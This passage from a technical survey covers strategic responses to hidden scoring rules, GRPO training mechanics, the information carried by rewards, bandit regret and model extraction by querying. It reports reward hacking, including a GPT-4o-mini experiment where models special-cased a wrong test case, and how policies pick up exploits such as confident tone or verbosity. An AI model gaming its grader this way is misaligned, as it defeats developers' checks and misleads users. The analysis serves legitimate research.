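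These agents act on whatever they see, however unreliable it is. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, compare them with agents who also have a prior and know how noisy the signal is. The scoring rule is linear with weights w, as in the model of Bechavod and colleagues, and each agent sees a signal

s = w + noise

where the noise in each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Before seeing the signal, a Bayesian agent believes that w is normal with mean m and with variance γ² in each weight.

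To combine the two, consider a single weight. The logarithm of its posterior probability is, up to a constant,

−(w − m)² / 2γ² − (s − w)² / 2σ²

The posterior is also normal, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives (w − m)/γ² = (s − w)/σ², and solving for w gives

posterior mean = m + b(s − m), where b = γ² / (γ² + σ²)

The agent moves its estimate a fraction b of the way from its prior to the signal. This fraction is near 1 when the signal is much more precise than the prior and near 0 in the opposite case.

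The agent then chooses x′ to maximise her expected score minus the cost ½(x′ − x)ᵀA(x′ − x), with cost matrix A, as in the model of Bechavod and colleagues. Since the score is linear, only the posterior mean matters, and it takes the place of the group's estimate in their best response:

x′ − x = A⁻¹ [ m + b(s − m) ]

A naive agent treats the signal as exact, so she changes her features by A⁻¹s. This is the same formula with b = 1, however noisy the signal is.

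### What the prior does to an exploit

Suppose an automated grader scores essays with a weight of 1 on quality and 2 on length. Both features take the same effort to change, so A is the identity matrix. A student who knew the rule would raise quality by 1 and length by 2. Her score would rise by 5, and the changes would take 2.5 units of effort.

A student who expects quality to count and length not to has a prior mean of (1, 0). The signal equals the true weights on average, so her average response is (1, 2b), which is (1, 0.4) when b = 0.2 and (1, 1.6) when b = 0.8. A student whose prior mean is already (1, 2) raises length by 2 on average whatever b is, and by exactly 2 if she sees no signal.

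The table compares these students with a naive one. Here the prior variance is 1, so b = 0.2 corresponds to a noise variance of 4, and b = 0.8 to a noise variance of ¼.

| Student | Average change in (quality, length) | Average rise in score | Average rise minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Noisy signal, b = 0.2* | | | |
| Naive | (1, 2) | 5 | −1.5 |
| Prior mean (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | 1.8 | 1.06 |
| Prior mean (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 2.34 |
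| *Clear signal, b = 0.8* | | | |
| Naive | (1, 2) | 5 | 2.25 |
| Prior mean (1, 0) | (1, 1.6) | 4.2 | 2.26 |
| Prior mean (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 2.34 |

Naive students make the right change on average because their errors cancel out. But effort rises with the square of the change, so the errors still raise the average effort. When the signal is noisy, naive students do worse on average than if they had changed nothing. The student with prior mean (1, 0) misses most of the exploit in that case, but she wastes little effort.

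A confident but wrong prior is hard to correct. Confidence means a small prior variance γ², which makes b small even when the signal is fairly precise. If the first student's γ² were 0.01 instead of 1, b would be about 0.04 even with the clear signal, and she would lengthen her essay by only about 0.08.

Avasarala and colleagues also connect their model to groups who learn from their peers. For Bechavod and colleagues, a group's estimate was the projection of the rule onto what its members had seen. In Avasarala and colleagues' model, that projection is the prior mean, which the signal can correct. In the earlier bank example, the true weights on accounts and credit history were (0, 1), and one group estimated (½, ½). With b = ½, that group's average response becomes (¼, ¾), so it wastes a quarter of its effort on new accounts instead of half.

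The paper's main results are about fairness between groups with different costs, and it leaves the designer's accuracy for future work. Naive agents with lower costs can lose more from noise because they make larger changes. If changing an essay cost half as much, naive students would make changes twice as large, and with the noisy signal they would lose 3 on average instead of 1.5. Among Bayesian agents, the gap in net benefit between groups stays bounded and is often smallest when the designer reveals an intermediate amount.

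The formula depends on a linear rule and normal errors. It also gives every weight the same b, so it can't describe a student who is sure that quality counts but unsure about length. The signal is about the weights themselves, whereas a language model in training gets scores for whole responses, which add the effects of quality and length together.

### A list of possible rules

In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, cautious users judge each move by its worst outcome, without using probabilities, so they move only if every classifier on the announced list would accept the result.

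This can make a simple rule behave like a more complicated one. Suppose people have two features and form three equally large groups, at (−1, 0), (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). Only the middle group is qualified. People can move a distance of up to 2. A linear rule that accepts the middle group must also accept at least one of the outer groups, because the middle group lies on the line between them. Publishing the rule doesn't help, because everyone can then move equally far and the effective boundary is still a straight line. The best possible accuracy is two thirds.

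Now let the designer accept anyone whose first feature is at least 0, but announce a list of three rules:

- the first feature is at least 0
- the first feature is at least as large as the second
- the first feature is at least as large as the second with its sign reversed

The point (0, 0) satisfies all three rules. The middle group is at a distance of 1 from it, so its members move there and are accepted. Someone at (−1, 5) would have to move about 4.2 just to satisfy the second rule, so she stays put and the designer rejects her. The same is true of people at (−1, −5). The designer now classifies everyone correctly, although people in the outer groups could have been accepted by moving a distance of 1 if they had known the real rule.

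More generally, under full disclosure gaming can't raise the best achievable accuracy above what it would be if nobody moved, but with a list it can. This is because the real rule determines who is accepted, while the whole list determines who tries to be, and the designer can choose the two somewhat separately. Adding a rule to the list never enlarges the area that all the rules accept, so it discourages some people from moving. Accuracy improves if most of those people are unqualified and falls if most are qualified.

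On the artificial data where a list of three rules raised accuracy from 88.4% to 99.2%, a list of two reached 94.5%. A classifier trained as if nobody would game it was only 62.9% accurate once users responded. The real rule in the list of three was essentially the same as that classifier, so the improvement over 62.9% came from the other two rules, which the designer never applied. A list of three suited these data because the researchers had generated them from a combination of three linear rules.

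They also used survey records from Alabama to predict whether people had a job, and simulated how people would respond to the rule. The designer announced a range for each weight, and a regulator limited how wide the ranges could be. Accuracy rose as the limit loosened and then levelled off, at which point the designer no longer used all the ambiguity it was allowed. The researchers compared this with a designer who trained a classifier for full disclosure and added the ranges afterwards. As the ranges widened, that designer's accuracy quickly fell to 50%, which is chance level on this balanced dataset. Like the "optimistic firm" of Ghalme and colleagues, it had made the mistake of training for full disclosure when people would see less.

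For a fixed real rule, a longer list can only increase the effort qualified people need to be sure of getting in. But a designer who can use a list may choose a more lenient real rule, and in some experiments the effort needed fell at first as the list grew.

These results depend on users being cautious. A user willing to risk rejection might move to a point that only two of the three rules accept, and in the example above, an outsider who guessed the real rule would be accepted. Hikri and Rosenfeld chose worst-case reasoning partly because a designer can't observe users' private beliefs. Their assumption fits users who will do more to guarantee acceptance better than those who would take the risk.

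### A memory of old rules

The agents of Shao and colleagues estimate the current classifier, hₜ, from a weighted average of earlier ones:

estimate in round t ∝ hₜ₋₁ + γhₜ₋₂ + γ²hₜ₋₃ + …

People expect last year's rule to apply again when γ is near 0, and weigh all past rules about equally when γ is near 1. (This γ is unrelated to the prior variance above.) The designer sees each person's features after any change, and then the true label. One of its candidate rules would classify everyone correctly if people knew it, and the designer has to find that rule while making as few mistakes as possible.

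The bounds use four quantities. The Littlestone dimension d is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case when nobody games, and it measures how hard the candidate rules are to learn. N is the number of candidate rules, k_out is the largest number of feature sets that one person can choose from, and k_in is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features.

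| Setting | Worst-case number of mistakes, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Current rule public | d · k_out |
| Current rule hidden, upper bound | the smaller of N and d · k_in · k_out · ln(k_in · k_out) / (1 − γ) |
| Current rule hidden, lower bound for any γ | the smaller of N and d / (1 − γ) |
| Current rule hidden, lower bound as γ approaches 0 | d · k_in · k_out |

The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from stale beliefs. Suppose applicants can earn either of two certificates but not both. A bank that has accepted only certificate A for many years learns that it should accept only B, and switches. If γ = 0.9, the new rule outweighs the old one in applicants' estimates only after seven rounds. Until then, qualified applicants keep earning A and the bank keeps rejecting them, even though its rule is now correct. Changing the rule more often doesn't help, because it makes the average of past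 rules even less informative. The algorithm behind the upper bound instead waits for several mistakes before each update (12 when γ = 0.9).

The factor k_in arises for a different reason, which is that secrecy can also keep the designer from seeing people's real features. When the rule is public, the standard assumption is that people who can't get in don't move, so the designer sees the real features of everyone it rejects and can learn from its mistakes. People who don't know the rule may move even when they can't get in. If many starting points lead to the same place, the designer learns only that it wrongly rejected someone from one of them. Shao and colleagues show that the same factor appears even under a public rule if people with no chance of success move anyway.

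The bound of N comes from a cautious strategy in which the designer accepts anyone whom at least one remaining candidate rule would accept, and drops a rule whenever it leads to a wrongful acceptance. The number of mistakes then depends on the number of candidate rules, not on how long people's memories last.

The designer does worse if agents experiment. Shao and colleagues give an example with only two candidate rules, in which agents usually choose the option that has done best under past rules but sometimes try another at random. Even if the rate of experimentation falls over time in a standard way, the number of mistakes grows without limit. Qualified people still sometimes experiment and fail after the designer has found the perfect rule.

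### When hiding the rule helps its designer

Three of these models measure the designer's accuracy, and in all three, keeping a given pass-or-fail rule secret affects accuracy by keeping people out. As in the model of Ghalme and colleagues, secrecy therefore helps when most of the people it keeps out are unqualified.

The designer also has to predict what people will do. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, the designer knows people's prior exactly, and in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, it knows that they will assume the worst. In Shao and colleagues' model, the designer has to find the right rule while people respond to a mixture of its earlier rules, and secrecy increases the worst-case number of mistakes. When secrecy helps, the designer often does best by revealing part of the rule.

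Avasarala and colleagues don't measure accuracy, but their formula shows that graded scores are different. If the essay grader's designer cares about quality and regards extra length as gaming, the effect of hiding the weights depends on the students' prior mean. If it is (1, 0), hiding the weights reduces gaming. If it is (1, 5), students overestimate how much length counts, and hiding the weights makes gaming worse. They lengthen their essays by 4.4 on average with the noisy signal and by 2.6 with the clear one, while a fully informed student would add 2. If the prior mean is (1, 2), as it might be for a language model whose pretraining text describes what graders reward, hiding the weights doesn't reduce gaming at all.

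## What sampled rewards tell a policy

The essay-writing student in the last section received a noisy signal about each weight in the scoring rule. A policy in training gets only a score for each whole response. The training algorithm uses that score to change the policy's parameters, so the policy can learn only the information from the score that this change preserves.

### One training step

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, written θ, determine the probability of each next token given the prompt and everything written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y), the probability of the whole response.

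*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each step has four parts:

1. Sample a group of responses to each of a batch of prompts from the current policy. DeepSeekMath's own run used 64 responses per question.
2. Run the reward model on each response, which gives one number per response.
3. Turn each number into an advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than a baseline such as the group's average.
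4. Change θ so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Researchers call each sampled and scored response a rollout. Each training step samples from the policy as updated by the previous step, so the scores a policy receives depend on what it has already learned to produce.

The formula behind the fourth part comes from an older algorithm called REINFORCE. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which for a given prompt is

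E[ r(y) ] = Σ π(y) · r(y), summed over all possible responses

Changing θ changes π but not r. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to every parameter at once,

∇E[ r(y) ] = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ]

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. For each sampled response y, moving the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y) makes that response more likely. The algorithm moves them in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

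In practice the algorithm first subtracts a baseline b from the reward:

update ∝ average of ( r(y) − b ) · ∇log π(y)

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's responses (their probabilities always add up to one). But it makes the estimate much less noisy. If every score is between 90 and 100, the plain formula raises the probability of whatever response the policy samples, while a baseline of 95 lowers the probability of responses that scored below 95.

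These formulas do not contain the derivative of r. A reward model is a neural network, so anyone with its weights can calculate how its output would respond to small changes in its input, but REINFORCE uses only the scores of the sampled responses. Two reward models that give those responses the same scores therefore produce the same update, however much their scores differ on other responses.

The policy gets no derivative from the reward model because text is discrete, not because developers want to keep the reward model secret. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains that discreteness makes the objective non-differentiable. The policy either writes a word or doesn't, so there is no slightly different word through which a derivative could pass from the score back to the policy's parameters.

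### What group normalization removes

GRPO calculates the advantage of each response from the rewards of its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 2, 2, 3 and 5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. If the scores were 20, 20, 30 and 50, the mean and standard deviation would both be ten times larger, and the advantages would be the same.

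Subtracting the mean reward for each prompt removes the overall level of that prompt's scores. A policy can't learn from its advantages that its best answer to one prompt scored lower than its worst answer to another. This loses little of value, because the labellers' comparisons determined only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps between rewards, which indicates how likely a labeller is to prefer one response to another. On the scale that reward models use, a gap of 3 between the best and worst responses corresponds to a 95% chance that a labeller prefers the best one, and a gap of 30 to near certainty. Scores of 2.002, 2.002, 2.003 and 2.005 would also give the same advantages, although a labeller would be choosing almost at random. The policy therefore can't distinguish a strong predicted preference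 from a negligible one.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, which keeps the subtraction and drops the division. The advantages are then −1, −1, 0 and 2 for the first set of scores and ten times as large for the second. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that these advantages equal, up to a constant factor, each response's score minus the average score of the others in its group.

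Normalization works differently when the grader only passes or fails each response, as graders of mathematics and code often do. Suppose k of G responses pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. The standard deviation is then

s = √( k(G − k) ) / G

so a pass has advantage (G − k)/(Gs) and a failure has advantage −k/(Gs). Write ḡ₊ for the average of ∇log π(y) over the responses that passed and ḡ₋ for the average over those that failed. Adding up the contributions and dividing by G gives

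update = [ k(G − k) / (G²s) ] · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋) = s · (ḡ₊ − ḡ₋)

because k(G − k)/G² is s². Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived this identity, which leaves out the KL penalty. Without the division, the multiplier is s² instead of s. For a group of eight:

| Responses that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without |
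|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

By Bay and Yearick's identity, a prompt has the most influence under GRPO when its group is evenly split between passes and failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that GRPO's formula responds most strongly to prompts where nearly all responses get the same reward. That is true of individual responses, since a lone pass gets an advantage of 2.65, but not of the prompt as a whole. Dividing by the standard deviation makes nearly unanimous groups count for two thirds as much as evenly split ones, compared with less than half as much without the division.

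When every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no influence on the policy. A policy that always fails a prompt therefore gets the same advantages as one that always passes it. Bay and Yearick estimated how common this is from Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update, and with groups of 64, 17% would produce none.

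The groups that do produce an update give a biased estimate of the policy's pass rate. If the policy passes a prompt 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no pass. The average pass rate in the mixed groups is about 18%, so hard prompts look easier than they are. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

Reward models return graded scores, which rarely tie, so groups with identical scores are mainly a problem for pass-or-fail graders. With a reward model, normalization instead gives too much influence to groups whose scores barely differ. Dividing by the spread of the group's scores gives such a group about as much influence as any other, when it would otherwise have little.

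### One number for everything in a response

The score doesn't show which parts of a response raised it, and GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage. If a response scores well because of its clear first paragraph, the update also makes its digressions, mistakes and turns of phrase more likely.

Repeated sampling helps separate the features that affect reward from those that don't. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that features related to the reward keep correlating with it as the policy produces new samples, while the effects of unrelated features tend to cancel. For example, if a digression appears equally often in good and bad responses, training raises and lowers its probability by similar amounts. But if two features always appear together in the policy's responses, the policy can't learn from the scores which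 one raises the reward, however many samples it produces. The loan applicants had the same problem when their number of accounts and length of credit history always rose together.

The training formula can also favour a feature that the reward model doesn't reward. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that this favours long wrong answers even if the grader ignores length. The paper tested a corrected formula that removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had almost stopped rising, but not under the corrected formula, where wrong answers became much shorter without a loss of accuracy. The tests don't separate the effects of the two changes,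 but only the division by length directly favours long wrong answers. So a policy may become more verbose because of its update rule, even if its grader doesn't reward length.

Even perfectly accurate scores can reinforce something unwanted, as a 2025 experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini shows. Researchers gave the model short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as a special exception, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if that required a hack, it hacked 28% of the time. They then used another model and manual checks to keep only honest solutions, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the instruction in the prompt.

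On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same honest solutions made it hack less often. The probable reason is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. In half of these passages it mentioned the test cases, in about a third it said it intended to pass them, and in a fifth it identified the incorrect one. Training on the whole response made this reasoning more likely, along with the honest program at the end, and on new problems the reasoning sometimes led to a hack.

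The researchers trained other models on the same solutions to check whether the effect depended on a hidden trace specific to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o also hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less, but every model hacked more than it did when trained with the instruction left in. Training on reasoning about the tests adds little for a model that already reasons about them constantly, so the solutions' honest endings may have mattered more for those two.

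The experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, but the two are closely related. *DeepSeekMath* writes both gradients as an average of ∇log π(y) times a coefficient, which is 1 for every example in fine-tuning and depends on the reward in reinforcement learning. A bigger difference is that the researchers generated the responses under one prompt and trained on them under another, which most reinforcement learning doesn't do. They doubted that the same mechanism explains why leading models hack. They also didn't train on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would have tested their explanation most directly. The experiment does show that labeling an outcome correctly doesn't determine which of the steps leading to it training will strengthen.

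### The reward inside an optimal policy

So far a score looks like a poor source of information about the reward model. Yet in the ideal case, training transfers almost the whole reward model into the policy. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective was

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log[ π\*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β · log Z

Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so anyone who has the optimal policy, the starting policy and β can calculate the reward of any response, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

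In the earlier example, the starting policy gave two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scored them 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.768 and 0.232. The logarithms of the ratios of optimal to starting probability are −0.16 and 0.84, which differ by 1, the same as the gap between the scores.

*Direct Preference Optimization* uses this relationship to fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also proves that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the missing constant doesn't affect that policy.

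The reward is encoded in the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so the trained policy's probabilities aren't enough to recover it. In the example, someone who saw only those probabilities would conclude that the reward model scored the worse response higher. A program can compare the two policies during training, but the trained policy doesn't normally have access to the earlier policy's probabilities when it generates a response. Its knowledge of the reward is implicit in the sense defined earlier. Whether a policy also represents rewards internally is a separate question, which researchers study by examining its network.

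### Why real training falls short of the optimum

The formula for π\* requires the correct probability for every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-3's, allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on only 5.3 million rollouts, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*.

Some of the missing responses could matter a great deal. Suppose the starting policy gives one response with probability one in a billion, the reward model scores it 3 points above everything else, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies its weight by e³⁰, or about 10¹³, so the optimal policy would give that response more than 99.9% of the time. But even if all 5.3 million rollouts answered this one prompt, the starting policy would have only about a 0.5% chance of sampling the response, and its score can't enter an update unless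 the policy samples it.

Training methods also depart from the objective in the formula. Some developers drop the KL penalty when a fixed program does the grading, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* does, and with β = 0 there is no longer a formula that recovers the reward from the ratio. Group normalization changes the result in another way. If groups are large and the penalty applies exactly, training can settle only where the policy is proportional to

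π₀(y) · e^( r(y) / (βs) )

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards that the trained policy receives on that prompt. The log-ratio then gives the right order of responses and the right relative gaps between them. But the scale differs from prompt to prompt, so the ratio can't show that the reward model cares more about one prompt than another.

### How scores reach responses that nobody sampled

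A language model uses the same parameters to produce every response, so an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probability of many others. If a policy instead stored a separate number for every response, the score for one would give it almost no information about the others. Making that response more likely would only take probability away from the rest, including any that the reward model would have scored higher.

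Morris and colleagues tested how small such a shared change can be. They froze all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct except 13 adjustable numbers, 26 bytes in total, and trained those by reinforcement learning on 7,500 math word problems. Accuracy on separate test problems rose from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes can't store the answers to thousands of problems, so the improvement must have come from a general change in how the model responds. But in another of the paper's evaluations, the untrained model scored 88% on the same kind of problem, so some of the 15-point gain may come from how the model presented its answers rather than from better reasoning.

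Rewards from easy tasks can also improve a policy's performance on harder ones. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a small model trained only on grade-school problems nearly doubled its accuracy on a set of harder tests that included competition problems. The paper concludes that training reinforced sound reasoning the model could already do. Training on narrow sets of questions worked less well when the prompt format didn't suit the model.

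An exploit can spread in the same way. If a confident tone raises scores on medical questions, the same parameters may also produce that tone on legal questions, where nobody has tested whether it raises scores. How far the exploit spreads depends on which responses the policy treats as similar, and the reward model may group them differently. Extrapolating from a few scores worked in the model of Bechavod and colleagues because the rule was linear, but a reward model may not be so regular.

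### How many bits a reward carries

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a score can reveal. A result that had probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so surprising results carry more. If a policy passes with probability p, the average for a pass-or-fail reward is its entropy:

H(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
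|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

A rare pass is very informative, but a policy that passes 1% of the time gets about 99 uninformative failures for each pass. A policy that always passes learns nothing from its rewards.

As Morris and colleagues note, a group of k responses carries at most k times this amount, and it often carries much less. Suppose eight attempts at a problem contain only three different final answers, at most one of which is right. Either one of the three is right or none is, so the grader's marks can form only four patterns, and the group carries at most 2 bits about which answer is right.

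In ordinary training on text, by contrast, every token gives the model a correct answer to learn from. John Schulman and colleagues made this comparison in *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA is a method that freezes a model and trains a much smaller set of added weights. One of their experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per response. The smallest version of LoRA has about 3 million trainable weights on the model they used, so they expected it to have enough capacity, and it learned as well as the fully trained model. On large supervised datasets, small versions of LoRA fell behind. These results fit the argument and show that a small change to the model is enough, but they don't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

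Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) extends the comparison to compute. Ord estimates that each token of pretraining text gives a model up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later. A reasoning model might write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a success-or-failure signal, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. Ord estimates that the information gained falls overall by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

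The comparison is even worse for a weak policy. Suppose an untrained model has to guess the next word from 100,000 possibilities. If it sees the right word, it gains about 17 bits. If it guesses and learns only whether it was right, it gains about 0.0002 bits on average, and it needs around 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of being right at least once. In pretraining, each tenfold rise in the chance of a correct answer takes a similar amount of compute. A policy that had to improve as much from pass-or-fail rewards alone would learn almost nothing per guess for most of its training.

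Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow abilities. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that a developer needs 10,000 times more of this training to match the benefit of 100 times more computing when the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are limited.

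### Whether the limit matters

The one-bit limit applies to a single pass-or-fail result, but reinforcement learning can use other kinds of reward. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each step of a solution and giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that followed it. Lu (2025) explains in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* that separate advantages for each step raise the limit but make it harder to work out which step deserves the credit.

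This objection is especially strong for reward models because they return graded scores. Eight different scores can come in 40,320 orders, so the ranking of a group of eight can carry up to 15 bits, or nearly 2 per response. The sizes of the gaps between scores can add more. A 32-bit number can hold at most 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a policy could extract more than a few useful bits, and much of the detail in a reward model's score is probably noise. Graded scores therefore make the estimate several times larger, which is a small change compared with a factor of 1,000 or more.

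A one-bit reward can change billions of parameters, but the update still contains at most one bit of information about the grader. Someone who knows the policy and the response can calculate ∇log π(y) without running the grader. The grader contributes only the number that multiplies this gradient, and no calculation based on the responses and their scores can contain more information about the grader than they do. The gradient determines how the policy's behaviour changes, and one bit can still change it a lot.

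The speed of reinforcement learning on language models is a better reason to doubt that the shortage matters. Developers often see large gains after a few hundred steps, and sometimes after about ten. This would be impossible if the number of bits determined how much a model improved.

The few bits are probably effective because a reward concerns only success at the task. Pretraining teaches a model to predict everything about a text, including the exact wording of hastily written comments. The 13-number experiment of Morris and colleagues supports this explanation. With the same 13 numbers, supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% accuracy, against 91% for reinforcement learning. The researchers argue that a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to use its limited capacity on all of them.

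Even when the bits a policy gets from its rewards are relevant to the task, they are enough only if the policy is already close to what the reward favours. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch had to learn everything from their rewards, and they needed far more play than a person does. A language model has already learned to write, reason and program in pretraining, so a few bits can select among things it can already do, though they couldn't teach it a language. On this view, Ord's arithmetic is right and explains why reinforcement learning depends so heavily on a strong starting policy. This account is speculative, and nobody has measured how many useful bits a policy takes from its rewards.

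It also assumes that the reward measures what the developers want. If the reward model overrates confident answers, the bits select for sounding confident just as precisely. A policy needs very few bits to adopt an exploit that it can already produce. Picking out one habit from a thousand takes about 10 bits, while a reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 112 billion. At one bit each, the 5.3 million rollouts of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would supply only about 1/20,000 of the bits in such a reward model, but enough to pick out one habit from a thousand about 500,000 times.

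## Learning a hidden scoring rule by trial and error

A policy's rewards carry too little information to specify a whole reward model, but an agent can learn to score well without knowing the whole rule. The number of attempts it needs depends on what each attempt reveals, what the agent already expects and how well it chooses what to try. Most of what researchers know about this comes from bandit theory and from security research on attackers who probe a classifier to fool it.

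### Bandit feedback and regret

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees the reward of that action and no other. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. The agent has to divide its attempts between actions that have paid well and actions it knows little about. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the total reward it loses over T rounds by not always choosing the best action:

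regret = sum over T rounds of (reward of the best action − reward of the action taken)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees some relevant information before each choice. Training against a reward model fits this description, with the prompt as the context, the response as the action and the score as the reward. Liu and colleagues note that many training methods simplify the problem in this way and treat prompts as independent. *REBEL* (2024) notes that the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the response.

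The cost of bandit feedback is clearest in comparison with full information, where the agent learns after each round what every action would have earned. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, derive bounds for both cases with one argument. Thompson sampling is a method that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given everything the agent has seen so far. For each round, Russo and Van Roy define

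Γ = (expected regret)² / (information gained about which action is best)

The expected regret in a round is therefore √(Γ × information gained). Over all rounds the agent can't gain more information than it lacked at the start, which is the entropy H of its prior over which action is best. The sum of the square roots is largest when the information arrives evenly, at H/T per round, so if Γ never exceeds some fixed value,

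expected regret ≤ T · √(ΓH/T) = √(ΓHT)

Γ is at most ½ with full information. With bandit feedback it can be as high as K/2, because trying one action may reveal nothing about the others. If the expected reward is linear in d known features of the action, Γ is at most d/2, so the bound depends on the number of features rather than the number of actions. If the agent considers all K actions equally likely to be best, H = log K.

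The table applies these bounds to 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The last column assumes a prior that gives one action a 90% chance of being the best and divides the remaining 10% equally among the others.

| Feedback | Bound on regret | No idea which action is best | 90% sure of one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | √(½HT) | 186 | 71 |
| Bandit, linear in 10 features | √(½dHT) | 588 | 225 |
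| Bandit, unrelated actions | √(½KHT) | 5,877 | 2,254 |

When H = log K, the full-information bound is of order √(T log K), and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. For unrelated actions, a tighter analysis removes the logarithm and gives a bound of order √(KT), which is also the best possible order.

The difference is extreme for text. By the earlier figure, a single prompt has 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens. By these bounds, 11,000 rounds of full information are enough to bring regret down to an average of 0.1 per round. With bandit feedback, the agent would need on the order of 10⁹⁴ rounds if the responses' rewards were unrelated. About 11 million rounds would be enough if rewards were linear in 1,000 known features.

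Theorists therefore often assume a linear reward. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) makes this assumption and describes it as widely used. The assumption is partly realistic, because the last layer of a reward model is usually linear in the features that the rest of the network computes. But theorists also assume that the learner knows those features, and a policy has no access to them.

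The guaranteed benefit of a prior also depends on the prior being accurate. Russo and Van Roy average regret over the agent's own prior, which assumes that the prior is right about how often each action is best, so their bound doesn't cover an agent that is confident and wrong.

### How many queries reveal a rule

Regret measures what an agent loses while it learns, but an attacker who only wants to discover the rule cares about the number of queries, meaning inputs submitted for a score or a decision. If the score is w · x + b, with d features, the rule has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each exact score gives one equation. So d + 1 queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent.

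Suppose the essay grader from earlier scores an essay by adding its quality to twice its length. Essays with quality and length of (3, 4), (4, 4) and (3, 5) score 11, 12 and 13. Raising quality alone adds 1 and raising length alone adds 2, so these scores determine both weights and the constant b, which is zero. Essays of (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 6) would score 11, 14 and 17, which determine only the sum of the two weights, 3.

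Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy the kind of models companies offered through online prediction services. Most of the services returned a probability with each decision. In logistic regression, the log odds are linear in the features, so each probability gave a linear equation in the model's weights. The researchers recovered their test models almost exactly with 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

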